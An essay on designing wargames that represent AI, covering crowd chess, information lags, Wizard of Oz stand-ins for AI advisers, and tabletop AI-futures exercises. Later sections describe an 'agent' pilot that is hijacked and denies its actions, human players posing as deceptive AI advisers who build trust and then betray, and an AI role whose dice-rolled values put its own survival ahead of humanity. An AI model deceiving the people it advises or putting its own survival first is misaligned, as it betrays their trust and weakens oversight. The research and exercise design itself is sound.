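Some large tests of giving one side many players come from chess. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a game against anyone who wanted to vote on the moves. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters. They had 24 hours to vote on each reply to Kasparov, with four teenage experts recommending moves, and they played the move with the most votes. After four months and 62 moves, 51% of the voters chose to resign.

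Kasparov won, but according to Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World*, he said the game took more energy than any other in his career. The crowd of mostly ordinary players held out so long partly because bad votes tend to scatter. A position may have thirty legal moves, so even if half the voters choose at random, each bad move gets only a few percent of the vote, and the experts' favourites still win. Once, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves, with no effect on the game.

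Nielsen attributes the rest of the crowd's strength to coordination. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old and one of the four recommended experts, spent much of her time on the players' forum. She collected the best ideas, exchanged analysis with grandmasters, and kept a public tree of possible moves and replies. From move 10 to move 50, the crowd always played the move she recommended. An earlier crowd, organised differently, had lost easily to Anatoly Karpov, another former champion.

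Readers who commented on Nielsen's essay gave the crowd less credit. One argued that Kasparov was really playing Krush and a few grandmasters, while everyone else followed their advice. He added that having a day per move greatly helps weaker players, who can consult books and try variations on a real board. Another reader, who had voted in the game, said he had stopped looking at anyone else's suggestions by move 18. Nielsen replied that many people made small contributions, which reached the board through Krush.

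On either account, most of the choosing happened before the vote. A designer who wants to use a crowd should find someone like Krush before recruiting more voters.

A crowd did better in 2025, when more than 143,000 people on the website Chess.com drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, according to LatestLY's *Chess Grandmaster Magnus Carlsen Is Forced Into a Draw* (2025). Chess.com had predicted a clear win for Carlsen. Each side again had 24 hours per move. The game began from a shuffled starting position, so standard opening theory was of little use, and it lasted 32 moves.

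*Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, by TarjeiJS, reports a total of 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 a move. On average, about one player in nine voted on each move. Five coaches discussed plans with the crowd and suggested how Carlsen might reply.

The crowd nearly lost the game on its fifth move. About 35% of voters chose a natural-looking move that would have given away a piece, and it came within 700 votes of being played. Voting filters out mistakes that differ from voter to voter, but not a mistake that thousands of voters share.

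Carlsen said that his opponents had played "very, very sound chess", though perhaps not the most enterprising moves. Voting tends to produce such play because it favours moves that many people find reasonable. The conference's participants were more interested in machines whose moves had surprised the experts. A strange but brilliant plan would probably lose a vote unless someone the voters trusted argued for it, as Krush did in 1999 for a new tenth move that Kasparov called great. To find unusual strategies, the stand-in should choose from the crowd's suggestions without a vote.

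Two games are not much evidence, and other crowds have done worse. Paul mentions in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024. Carlsen drew with a crowd in 2002, when he was 11, and beat one in 2014. Counting Karpov's win, the crowds lost four of these six games and drew two. Tens of thousands of people with expert help and a day per move can sometimes draw with the best player in the world, but they haven't shown that they can beat him.

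### A human team and many copies of one model

An AI that considers many options at once might consist of many copies of one model running in parallel. Some differences between these copies and a large human team would make the copies more effective, while others would make them less effective.

Copies of an AI can exchange text much faster than people can talk. The copies could all read each other's plans before any of them revised its own, which a dozen officers can't do in an hour. Copies also start from the same training, so they have less to explain to each other. The umpire can imitate some of this by giving the AI side a shared document and stopping that side's clock while its players read each other's plans.

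But copies with the same training may also make the same mistakes. If we assume that the quality of any two copies' plans has a correlation of 0.9, the gain from numbers shrinks to √(1 − 0.9), or about 0.32, of what it would be if the plans were independent. With perfect judgement, a hundred copies would gain about 0.79 standard deviations, less than four independent officers would. Ten thousand copies would gain about 1.2, still less than eight independent officers would.

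These figures measure only the benefit of having more players. If a single copy of the AI plans better than any officer, the group's plans will be better on average, and no number of ordinary players can represent that. The people running the copies could also make them less alike by giving each one different instructions or information, or have most of them test plans in simulation.

Members of a varied human team are less likely to all overlook the same thing than copies of one AI are, so in this respect the team overstates the AI's strength. To simulate shared blind spots, a designer could recruit the whole AI side from one branch of the army and give everyone the same briefing. The unaided side would then have a chance to find something that all its opponents had missed.

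## Giving one side fresher information, faster orders and freer communication

When the two sides of a wargame sit in separate rooms, only the umpire sees the whole board, on a master map in a third room. Each side's reports show only its own units and the enemy units those units can see.

Because all reports and orders pass through the umpire, a designer can favour one side by changing when they arrive and what they contain, without having to give the two sides different pieces or clocks.

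### Late reports and late orders

Delaying the unaided side's reports simulates an AI that analyses sensor data quickly. Breaking Defense gives the example of video from surveillance drones, which human analysts take much longer to work through than an AI does. The umpire can photograph the master map every turn, then base the AI side's report on the newest photograph and the unaided side's on an older one.

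The designer has to decide whether the lag also covers the unaided side's own units. If so, the lag represents a headquarters whose brigades are slow to report. Keeping that side's own positions current makes the handicap milder and the game less confusing.

An order lag represents staff work. A commander may decide in a minute to attack through a valley, but the staff then have to work out which road each unit will take and when, what artillery will support it, and where it will refuel. An AI might do this work almost instantly, so the designer delays only the unaided side's orders.

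While the unaided side's units wait for new orders, the umpire should let them defend themselves and follow simple standing orders, such as holding a bridge and falling back to a ridge if a larger force attacks. A real battalion that meets enemy tanks doesn't need permission from headquarters to shoot. If units could do nothing while they waited, the delay would represent paralysed troops rather than a slow staff. Cancelling an order should take as long as giving one, since the staff have to undo the same arrangements.

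Players whose reports lag learn too late that a plan has gone wrong, while players whose orders lag can see it going wrong but can't stop it in time.

### How two short lags add up

Many wargames use a map divided into hexagons, or hexes. Any hex has 6 neighbours, then a ring of 12 hexes at distance two, and in general 6k hexes at distance k. The number of hexes within distance r, including the one in the middle, is therefore

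1 + 6(1 + 2 + … + r) = 1 + 3r(r + 1)

Suppose the unaided side wants to shell an enemy unit that can move up to two hexes a turn. If reports are current and orders take effect before the enemy moves again, the unit is in the hex shown on the report. If reports lag by one turn, the unit may have moved up to two hexes, so it could be in any of 19 hexes. If orders also lag by one turn, it can move up to two more hexes before the shells land, so it could be in any of 61.

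| Total lag | Unit moving 1 hex a turn | Unit moving 2 hexes a turn | Unit moving 4 hexes a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 turn | 7 | 19 | 61 |
| 2 turns | 19 | 61 | 217 |
| 3 turns | 37 | 127 | 469 |

The unit that moves two hexes could be in any of 19 hexes after one turn of lag and any of 61 after two, because the area it can reach grows roughly with the square of the distance. If the shelling covers one hex and its six neighbours, and the unit is equally likely to be anywhere it can reach, the chance of a hit falls from 37% with one turn of lag to 11% with two. Tracking several units is harder still, since three such units could be in 6,859 combinations of hexes after one turn and 226,981 after two.

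These figures are upper limits, because rivers and mountains block some routes and a column that was driving towards a town is probably still on the road to it. The lags also matter much less against targets that don't move. A unit shelling a bridge can use last week's map, and troops defending a town know where the enemy has to come, so the same two lags are a much heavier handicap in a battle of manoeuvre than in a siege.

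Lags also give the AI side more chances to react. If the unaided side has both lags, its first response to an event in turn 3 takes effect in turn 5. By then the AI side has given orders in turns 3, 4 and 5.

### Separate rooms, lost messages and forgeries

According to Breaking Defense, the US Army expects AI to help scattered command posts work together by passing intelligence and orders quickly over secure networks. To represent this, the designer splits up only the side without AI. Its division commander and staff sit in one room, each brigade commander sits in a separate room, and the umpire carries their messages, perhaps holding each one until the next turn.

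Holding messages for a turn is a bigger handicap than it seems, because most useful conversations need a reply, and the reply is held too. If a brigade commander asks in turn 3 whether to withdraw, the division commander reads the question in turn 4, and the answer arrives in turn 5.

The delays add up when several people are involved. Suppose one brigade sights an enemy unit in turn 3. The division commander reads the report in turn 4 and asks another brigade to attack, and that brigade reads the order in turn 5. If there is an order lag as well, the attack begins in turn 6. By then the enemy unit, if it can move two hexes a turn, could be in any of 127 hexes.

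Splitting a team may also change who makes its decisions, which can affect results even without any delay. *Performance Measure Analysis of Command and Control Organizational and Task Structures* (Smith, 1996) describes an experiment in which 24 officers, in four teams of six, competed with their own teammates for scarce equipment. Everyone saw the same picture of the battle, but some games added a layer of command between the competing players and the overall commander. The researchers expected this layer to help when one of the competing players owned the equipment and to hinder when neither did. Smith concludes, with qualifications, that the experimental conditions made a statistically significant difference. To avoid testing two things at once, a designer should give both sides the same chain of command and separate only the unaided side's players.

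An umpire who relays the players' messages can also lose some to represent jamming or deliver false ones to represent hacking. Breaking Defense suggests these methods for games played on computers, but they work just as well with written notes. If each message has a 20% chance of being lost, a question and its answer both arrive only 64% of the time.

The AI side can write the forgeries itself, perhaps one each turn, so the stand-in has to work out which lie would be most useful. Before the game, the umpire should warn everyone that messages from other players may be false, and promise that the umpire's own rulings never will be. Otherwise players who notice a contradiction will assume that someone running the game has made a mistake.

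A forged message may do most of its damage after the players discover it, because they will probably start asking for confirmation of every important order. If messages take a turn each way, each confirmation will delay an order by two turns.

### What the umpire writes down

With all four devices in use, the umpire may have to spend turn 6 issuing a report about turn 4, carrying out orders from turn 5 and accepting orders for turn 7. Nobody can keep track of all this reliably from memory.

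| Device | Entry for each turn | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Report lag | Position and condition of every unit, and a copy of each report | Giving the unaided side the current map |
| Order lag | Each order, the turn it arrived and the turn it takes effect | Moving a unit too early or forgetting its order |
| Separate rooms | Sender, recipient, text, turn sent and turn due | Delivering a message to the wrong room or at the wrong time |
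| Lost and false messages | The original text, the text delivered and the reason for the change | Accidentally exposing a forgery in a later report |

The opening turns need a special rule, because there are no old positions to report and no earlier orders to carry out. The simplest solution is to show both sides the starting positions and have the unaided side write its first orders before play begins.

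Good records don't help when the umpire and the players understand an order differently. *An Analysis of C4I Effectiveness Using the RESA Wargame* (Adams and Glass, 1994) had to discard three of its 27 runs of a computerised naval game because of misunderstood orders, even though experienced technicians typed in the commands. An umpire can catch many of these errors by reading each order back to the player.

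### More detailed intelligence in a naval game

Adams and Glass, two officers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, ran those games to find out how much a commander gains from better intelligence. (C4I stands for command, control, communications, computers and intelligence.) Twenty-four US naval officers played one at a time against a scripted enemy. Each commanded an aircraft carrier and its escorts, and had to bomb a nuclear site in North Korea while protecting the carrier from 15 bombers.

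The researchers randomly assigned six players to each of four levels of intelligence, which differed in how detailed the briefings and updates were. When the enemy bombers took off, for example, players at the lowest level learned only that aircraft of unknown type and number had left three bases. Players at the highest level learned that three groups, each with five bombers and four fighters, appeared to be heading for the carrier.

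From the lowest level of detail to the highest, an average of 15.3, 18.3, 22.5 and 17.3 attacking aircraft reached the target. The differences were not statistically significant. If detail had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about 46% of the time (p = 0.456). Results varied far more between individual players than between groups, ranging from 8 aircraft to 34 at the second-highest level. More detail didn't help the defence either. At every level, players shot down an average of about five or six of the 15 bombers before the bombers could fire.

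Adams and Glass suspected that the players with the most intelligence had suffered from "information overload", partly because of the length of the update messages. This is doubtful because the updates printed in the thesis are not longer at the highest intelligence level than at the level below. Each group had six players, so the drop may well be due to chance.

The players' own accounts suggest that the extra detail may also have had so little effect because it did not change their plans much. Those with better intelligence found it more valuable, but it did not significantly change the routes they chose for their attacks.

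All four groups received updates at the same points in the game, so the experiment tested detail rather than freshness. Designers can still learn from it that longer reports may not make the AI side stronger.

### Fresher information in air combat

Information made a much larger difference in exercises with real aircraft. In the mid-1990s, the US Air Force compared F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16, a data network that shares the position of every aircraft its members detect. RAND analysed the results in *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005). The pilots flew more than 12,000 sorties, in fights ranging from two aircraft against two to eight against 16. A radar aircraft guided the F-15s both with and without Link 16.

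By day, the F-15s with voice radio scored 3.10 simulated kills for every loss, and those with Link 16 scored 8.11. At night, the ratios were 3.62 with voice radio and 9.40 with Link 16. Link 16 multiplied the ratio by about 2.6 in both cases.

Voice radio has an effect similar to a report lag. A controller can read out the positions of only about three aircraft every ten seconds, and a jet flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in that time. RAND's researchers treated a position less than a second old as fully useful, one between one and ten seconds old as a quarter as useful, and anything older as useless. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, and each can carry an accurate position for one aircraft.

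Pilots who had used Link 16 told the researchers that they no longer had to build a picture of the battle in their heads while listening to the radio. They used the time they saved to fight differently. A wingman, the second pilot in a pair, could attack instead of standing guard. Pilots could approach an enemy from a good position before their own radar had detected it, or chase it towards colleagues who were waiting with their radars off. Such changes in decisions were largely missing from the naval game.

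The exercises can't show how much of the gain came from fresher information alone, because Link 16 also made the pilots' information more complete and accurate and displayed it on a screen. The explanation of why it helped rests mainly on interviews with a few pilots. The 2.6 figure is also specific to fast aircraft, since a ten-second-old position is still good enough for finding a column of trucks. For a ground battle, the lag should depend on how far units move in a turn.

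Link 16 involves no AI. The pilots had the same aircraft and similar training in both conditions, so the exercises show how large an advantage a side can gain from better information alone.

### Why people struggle with delays

The psychologist Berndt Brehmer used a computer game to study whether players make allowances for a lag once they are used to it. The player is a fire chief who sees a map of a forest, receives reports of fires and sends out fire-fighting units while the fires keep spreading.

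*Achieving what cannot be done*, by Brehmer and Nählinder, summarises Brehmer's earlier firefighting experiments with three kinds of delay. Units took time to travel and put out fires, orders took time to have any effect, and reports came in late. The second delay resembles an order lag and the third a report lag. Players quickly learned to cope with travel time by sending many units at once, but they had considerable trouble with the other two delays. This is probably because players can see a unit crossing the map, but have to infer that a report is old or that an order hasn't taken effect yet.

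Late reports also make it harder to learn from mistakes. *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* points out that when feedback comes late, people have to remember which situation and which action may have produced it. A report in turn 6 that an attack failed may be about an order from turn 4, and the players have given many other orders since. The umpire can help by marking every report with the turn it describes and giving the players a list of their past orders. A real staff would have both, so this doesn't weaken the handicap unfairly.

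Players handled even visible delays rather crudely. In an experiment with the fire game, Brehmer and Nählinder had ten students fight 28 fires each. A nearby fire needed one unit and a distant fire needed four, but the students sent an average of 3.2 units to nearby fires and 4.2 to distant ones. They also moved most of their units around the forest before any fire had started.

In a second experiment, with 40 students, those who could not move units in advance failed to distinguish between fires that needed different numbers of units. Those who could move them in advance did better. Brehmer and Nählinder conclude that moving units early lets people avoid having to learn the delays.

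If officers behave like these students, an unaided side with lags will send too many units to each crisis and spread out its reserves in advance. Spreading out reserves is a sensible way to fight with slow information, so designers should let players do it before the first turn. Otherwise players lose one of the best responses a real army would have to a faster opponent.

### When the unaided side stops trying

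Players whose orders keep arriving too late may decide that nothing they do matters. They may then dig in, repeat last turn's orders or start chatting, and the AI side will win against people who are barely playing. The umpire can watch for this in the written orders, which are likely to get shorter and more alike.

Vague reports can have a similar effect. In the naval game, players given the two lowest levels of intelligence said the updates showed that something was happening but were too imprecise to act on.

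The designer can give the unaided side a goal it can reach, such as holding a town for six turns. It also helps to tell the players about the lags and ask them to find the best way to fight despite them, because players who think the umpire is being slow or unfair have less reason to keep looking for a solution.

### When players know too much

An umpire who knows the current positions can easily give them away. If the players order an attack on an empty hex and the umpire asks "Are you sure?", they learn that the enemy may have moved, which the report lag was supposed to hide. A pause or a smile can also give this away, as can a conversation between the two sides over lunch.

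Using two umpires prevents many of these leaks. One keeps the master map and never meets the players. The other visits the unaided side's rooms and sees only the papers that side may see. Adams and Glass used a similar arrangement, in which the person who ran the North Korean forces worked out of the player's sight.

The game's design can also let the AI side know too much, because giving it current information often means showing it every enemy unit on the map. An AI that can watch a thousand hours of video in a second won't find a battalion that no camera has filmed. It may also mistake a truck for a missile launcher, or a wooden decoy for a real tank. Poker programs beat people without seeing their cards, so a human stand-in who sees every unit isn't imitating that kind of skill.

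A better rule gives the AI side fresh reports with realistic gaps and errors. Suppose each real enemy unit has a 90% chance of appearing in a report, each decoy has a 50% chance of appearing as a real unit, and positions may be wrong by one hex. If the enemy has ten real units and five decoys, the AI side sees an average of nine real units and two or three false ones. It sees all ten real units only about 35% of the time.

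The AI side keeps most of its advantage despite these errors. A unit whose reported position may be off by one hex could be in any of seven hexes, compared with 61 for the side with both lags. But the stand-in now has to decide which reports to trust and whether to use a scout to check them.

The umpire should roll the dice once for each decoy and keep the result. If the umpire rolls again every turn, decoys will appear and disappear, and the AI side will soon work out which units are fake. Keeping the result is also more realistic, because an image-recognition program that mistakes a certain kind of wooden tank for a real one is likely to make the same mistake every time.

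Letting the unaided side place the decoys also gives its players something useful to do. Most of their plans lose value while they wait for orders to take effect, but a decoy works just as well after a two-turn delay.

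## Playing an AI adviser on one's own side

An AI can also work on the players' own side, drafting plans for a human commander. A person playing an enemy AI only has to produce good moves, because opponents never see the reasoning behind them. An adviser's teammates read its advice, ask about it and decide whether to follow it, and even a brilliant plan has no effect if the commander rejects it. A person playing an adviser therefore has to answer questions as an AI would, in addition to matching its planning.

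The handicaps from the previous sections can help with the adviser's planning. For example, six officers in a back room might play the adviser. The game clock stops while they take an hour to agree on a plan and send it to the commander as a single message.

Designers can now use a real language model as the adviser instead of a person. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College in which language models helped with staff wargaming, where officers test courses of action (candidate plans) before a commander picks one. A person is still useful when the designer wants to decide in advance how good the advice will be and when it will fail.

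### The Wizard of Oz method

Researchers who study how people use computers often have a hidden person play the part of a machine that nobody has built yet. They call this the Wizard of Oz method, after the novel in which an ordinary man behind a screen poses as a mighty wizard.

In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019), McNeese, Demir and colleagues studied drone crews in which a person played the AI. They told 22 pairs of students, serving as navigator and photographer, that their pilot was a "synthetic agent". The pilot was actually a trained experimenter in another room. Each crew communicated only by text and flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes over two long sessions, a week or two apart.

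The researchers staged three kinds of problems. Sometimes a display failed, and sometimes the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the crew needed. Near the end of the last mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot fly towards enemy territory and deny doing so. About 65% of crews overcame the display failures and 64% overcame the pilot's mistakes, but only 41% dealt with the cyberattack.

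Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 out of 5 after the first session to 3.54 after the second. This result is uncertain because the paper describes its rating scale in two opposite ways, though it treats the change as a loss of trust, and the overall difference between sessions was only borderline significant (p = 0.051). The hijacking also came shortly before the second questionnaire and may explain much of the fall.

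### Rules for the hidden person

*Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024) reports interviews with 20 researchers who had used the method. Nine said delays by the hidden person were a problem, and seven said it was difficult to keep that person hidden. Delays can make the person harder to hide. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), 13 participants (10.4%) guessed that a human was behind the supposed AI, mostly because of a typo or a slow reply.

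That study could exclude the 13, but a wargame can't easily drop a player, and one who guesses will probably tell the others. If each of eight players has a 10.4% chance of guessing, the chance that at least one does is about 58%.

If every answer appears a fixed time after the question, such as two minutes, players can't tell from the delay how hard the stand-in found it. When the stand-in finishes early, the computer or the umpire holds the message until the time is up. One of the researchers interviewed recommended this division of labour, in which the hidden person does a single well-defined task and the system simulates the delays and errors.

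Limiting the vocabulary removes jokes, hints and other signs that the adviser is human. McNeese and colleagues gave their pilot roughly the vocabulary of a real program from an earlier experiment, and gave the students templates for their messages. For a wargame, a form with spaces for the units, the route, the timing and the main risk would have much the same effect. It also stops a persuasive officer from talking players into advice they would have rejected from a machine.

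The stand-in also needs a script for errors, written before play, that specifies which advice will be wrong and how. There should be a separate rule for handling unplanned errors. In *Too good to be true* (2024), where a hidden person ran a robot, the researchers either discarded a participant's data after an unplanned error or noted the error in the record. The main researcher ran the robot and followed a strict script to avoid bias, because he knew what result the researchers hoped for. A designer would do better to use someone who doesn't know the hoped-for result.

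### The Mosaic games

The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments used a simple program, the Controller, in place of a human "AI emulator". Its designers say in OR/MS Today that it was not a true AI. In a footnote, they admit the irony of their original plan, in which a human would have emulated a machine that emulates a human.

The games tested Mosaic warfare, in which many small, often unmanned units replace a few large, expensive ones, and a commander combines them differently for each task. A human staff would struggle to compare so many combinations, so the approach depends on a program that can compare them. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) reports the results of three games set in about 2035.

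Each turn, the commander typed in the tasks, their order of importance, the acceptable risk and an estimate of the enemy's strength. The Controller assigned the tasks in order of importance through a kind of auction, in which units "bid" according to how well they could do each one. It then offered three courses of action, each with a figure of merit, a single number that combined the force's estimated effectiveness with how well the plan fitted the commander's instructions.

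The Controller knew only what the players believed about the enemy, while the umpire's model used accurate information. A team that misjudged the enemy therefore got bad advice, along with a number that was falsely reassuring.

Players who disliked all three plans could change their instructions and run the program again, but they could not write a plan themselves. The designers wanted to keep them from falling back on habit.

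The longer a team took to choose, the less effective its units became, by up to 40%. In a few cases this penalty was enough to make a larger, better-equipped force lose. The Controller estimated effectiveness with a model of attrition named after the engineer Frederick Lanchester. In the best-known version of the model, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units, so a force whose units are 40% less effective needs √(1/0.6), or about 1.29, times as many units as an otherwise equal enemy to break even.

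The designer can penalize each team for the time it uses instead of giving the two sides different clocks. Each team then chooses its own pace, and an adviser that saves time produces a visible benefit on the board. However, the designer has to set the penalty rate, and a high rate can decide the game.

In each game, a Mosaic team with the Controller and a Traditional team without it separately fought the same scripted enemy. Their forces had roughly equal total capability. The Mosaic team planned faster and more consistently, partly because its players regarded the Controller's plans as "85 percent solutions" that needed only adjustment. In the third and hardest game, both teams tried to attack in many places at once, but only the Mosaic team achieved its objectives. It lost more units, but its losses cost less than a third as much as the Traditional team's. The Traditional team spent so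 long on its fifth turn that it had no time to plan a sixth.

These results can't show how much the adviser helped, because the Mosaic team also had different units and more people. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the extra people may have let the Mosaic team plan more tasks at once, and that the Traditional team might have planned faster with a better tool. Without a live opponent, they also couldn't test a central claim of Mosaic warfare, that its complexity would overwhelm enemy commanders.

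### Why the players accepted the advice

The players accepted the Controller's recommendations so readily that its designers were "greatly surprised". The designers had expected resistance, and had even prepared for players to revolt against the arrangement. Some players credited the Controller with features that the designers knew it did not have. Players also used the figure of merit to choose between plans, although it was not a true measure of what a force could do.

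Clark and colleagues treat this as evidence that commanders can come to trust such a system, but I think the evidence is weak. Players eventually had to take one of the Controller's plans, and asking for new ones used up time, which reduced their effectiveness. A team might therefore accept a plan it only half believed in. Clark and colleagues note that the simplified game led players to accept plans "without significant question or analysis".

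The players did hesitate over unusual plans. They often questioned combinations of units they had never seen before, and some wanted to break them up and use the units elsewhere.

After the game, a designer can ask players how they think the adviser works. The researchers who identified the 13 suspicious participants used a similar question because it doesn't suggest that a person might be involved. In a wargame, the answers would also show which of the adviser's abilities the players had imagined.

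### Whether to tell players about the person

If players believe the adviser is a machine, the game can measure how they treat a machine's advice. If they know a colleague is writing the advice, the game can still measure whether it improves their plans and how long they take to use it, but their trust may depend more on what they think of the colleague. Telling players that a colleague is writing the advice is easier and avoids deceiving officers who may feel foolish afterwards.

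A designer can measure the effect of believing that an adviser is an AI by keeping the advice the same and changing only the adviser's label. *Two Many Cooks* (2021) proposes doing this in a cooperative video game, where one hidden player acts as both a "human" and an "AI" teammate and replies only with emoticons in both roles. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) makes a similar comparison with cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public, who get help from either an algorithm or a human analyst in identifying a military target.

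People can agree with a colleague for reasons that don't apply to a machine. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) put moral dilemmas to 165 people, some of whom answered alone as a control group. A second group heard six actors on a video call agree on answers that went against common moral views. A third heard the same kind of answer from a supposed AI, which was really a hidden person playing recordings. People in the video call often agreed aloud and then wrote a different answer on a private form. Their spoken and written answers differed 56% of the time, compared with at most 2.6% for people who heard the AI.

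A commander who knows that a colonel is playing the AI may accept a plan out of politeness. Whether or not the players know who is playing the AI, the umpire should have each player write down a private opinion of each plan before the team discusses it.

### How often the adviser should be wrong

A designer learns very little about trust from an adviser that is never wrong, because the best policy is to follow it blindly. Suppose an adviser is right 84% of the time and a commander working alone is right 70% of the time. A commander who always follows the advice is right 84% of the time, while one who could spot every bad plan and replace it with their own would be right about 95% of the time (0.84 + 0.16 × 0.70), if the adviser's errors don't fall on the problems the commander finds hardest.

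The 84% figure comes from *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, an experiment in which a simulated system looked for troops in satellite data. The system was right 84% of the time in one condition and 67% in the other, and the researchers did not tell participants either number. Participants could accept the system's answer or first review some of the data and a statement of its confidence. A designer can measure trust without a questionnaire by counting those reviews.

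Such percentages work over many trials, but a wargame may have only six turns. If the umpire rolls dice for each turn's advice, an 84% adviser will make no mistakes in about 35% of games, so the designer should choose the turns on which the adviser will fail. Comparing how often a team accepts good and bad plans then shows whether it can tell them apart. If it accepts nine in ten of both, it is simply agreeing with the adviser.

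The timing of the errors also matters. According to a review, *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues found that people new to an automated aid tended to trust it too much, but after some experience they used it too little, even when it outperformed them. Continuous feedback comparing its performance with theirs eliminated this underuse. An early failure might make players ignore good advice for the rest of a short game. A failure on the last turn would show how much they had come to trust the adviser.

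### Whether the adviser explains itself

Some Mosaic players asked how a proposed force would fight, including which units would need to communicate, what the manoeuvre would look like on a map and why each unit was necessary, but they couldn't get an answer from the Controller. A human emulator could have sketched all this in a few minutes. But people can explain plans they thought of themselves, whereas Clark and colleagues warn that the predictions of machine-learning models are hard to trace back to their inputs. A human stand-in who explains everything clearly may therefore be easier to understand than the AI adviser the army will get.

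Reasons also make bad advice more persuasive. Venerina and colleagues had their supposed AI give one group only its answer, and another group its answer with a sentence or two of moral philosophy. The group given reasons scored 1.23 on their index, where lower means more conformity, compared with 1.56 for the group given only answers. The group facing the human majority scored 1.12, which was not significantly different from the score for the AI with reasons. No group heard people give reasons, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations worked because they came from a machine.

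A designer can give several teams the same plans, including a few bad ones, and explain the reasons for the plans to only some of the teams. If explanations help, teams that get them should accept more of the good plans and fewer of the bad ones. If they accept more of both, the explanations have only made the adviser more convincing.

An adviser may also give explanations meant to mislead. *Deception Chess* describes a 2023 game in which three people acted as AI advisers to a chess player facing a computer. One was honest and two were secretly trying to make him lose. The player won, but at the end he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. That deceiver had given mostly good advice to build trust, and ran out of time to betray him. The deceiver had also tried to scare the player off a strong-looking move by warning of a danger to his queen. He thought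 he was making the danger up, but later analysis showed that it was real.

The player said he had concentrated on judging the moves rather than working out who was lying. A designer who had recorded only the result would have concluded that he knew whom to trust. One game between amateurs is weak evidence, and the player doubted that his approach would work against much stronger advisers.

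## Letting the umpire grant the AI abilities its player lacks

Extra time, teammates and information help the human player find the best plan a person could. If the AI is supposed to do something nobody at the table could, the umpire has to grant the ability. The player states an aim, perhaps with a rough plan, and the umpire rules on how well the far more capable AI would carry it out.

Role-playing games have long given characters skills that their players lack. Someone who plays a surgeon doesn't need to know how to remove an appendix. The player announces the operation, and the game master (the game's umpire) rolls dice to decide whether the patient lives. The game master can set the odds by looking up how often real surgeons succeed, but no such records exist for a superintelligence.

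### Ways to grant an ability

The designer can give the AI a list of abilities and add to it each round. This suits a game that covers several years, during which the AI improves. The designer has to decide before play when the AI gains each ability, and this timetable may affect the result more than anything the players do.

The umpire can also give the AI better odds. In *Intelligence Rising*, a game about competition to develop AI, the game master resolves actions by rolling several six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success, according to the players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. If one success is enough, an action succeeds 33% of the time with one die, 56% with two, 80% with four and 96% with eight. A designer could therefore represent a more capable AI with extra dice. Success never becomes certain, which is reasonable because even an excellent plan can fail.

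A look-ahead rule lets the AI side read its opponent's written orders before it commits to its own. This represents an AI that can predict what its opponent will do, and would be too generous for one that only reacts quickly. Suppose a convoy takes one of three roads and the enemy can ambush one of them. If both sides choose blindly, the ambush succeeds a third of the time. Under the look-ahead rule, an AI ambusher always succeeds and an AI convoy commander always escapes. The rule helps the ambusher more, because the convoy would have escaped two times in three without it.

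However, if the convoy commander secretly rolls a fair die to choose among the three roads, even a perfect predictor of people has only a one in three chance of guessing the right one. The umpire should keep such choices hidden from the AI side, which also gives the unaided side a good defence to discover.

A take-back rule lets the AI side see the result of its move, then undo it and try something else. This represents a mind that works out the consequences before it acts, but it can also let the AI side undo bad luck. Suppose the AI side has two plans, one with a 30% chance of success and one with a 60% chance, and can't tell which is which. If it picks blindly, it succeeds 45% of the time. Knowing which plan is better would raise that to 60%. But if it can try one plan, take it back after a failure and try the other with fresh dice, it succeeds 72% of the time.

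Practice rolls avoid this problem. The umpire resolves each plan five times as a rehearsal and tells the AI side how often each one worked. The player then commits to one, and the umpire rolls once for real. In the example, the AI side would succeed about 55% of the time.

With look-ahead and take-backs, the player still has to do the planning. If the umpire instead grants the AI more abilities or better odds, it can succeed in ways the player could not have planned, but the participants don't learn how it did so.

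The designer can also script the AI's actions in advance instead of using a player. Every group then faces the same AI, and the designer only has to describe what the AI achieves. But a scripted AI can't respond to anything the players do.

### Playing the AI in the AI Futures exercise

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a forecast in which companies develop superhuman AI by the end of 2027, partly by using AI to build better AI. It also runs a tabletop exercise in which people play through a similar scenario. One person plays the AI, and others take roles such as the US president, China and the head of an AI company.

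Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in a game with about a dozen people. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, and his character became more capable every round. Adler says that because he is not a superintelligence, his plans were probably all worse than a real one's would be.

The schedule made this harder. Three months contain more than 4,000 half-hours, so Adler had far less time to think than an AI would have had, even one thinking at human speed. The people playing governments and companies were also short of time, but they were imitating minds like their own.

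Adler rolled dice to determine the values of the AI he played, because the organisers think nobody yet knows how to make an AI behave as people want. The resulting AI wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. Rolling dice keeps the player's own view of AI out of this choice, though the organisers still decide which values are possible and how likely each one is.

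That roll can decide the whole game. In *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes a 2024 session run by Daniel Kokotajlo, in which he played the head of OpenAI. The game ended well, but only because the dice had given the AIs good values. Mowshowitz thought bad values were much more likely in such a scenario, and believed the game would then have ended badly one way or another. Near the end, the players agreed to pause AI development, but he judged the pause too loose to have worked.

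He left with a stronger sense of how hard it is for anyone to avoid handing decisions to AIs when their rivals are doing so. He also found that the result depended heavily on when the AIs gained certain abilities, especially superhuman persuasion. He thought the AIs were the hardest role to play.

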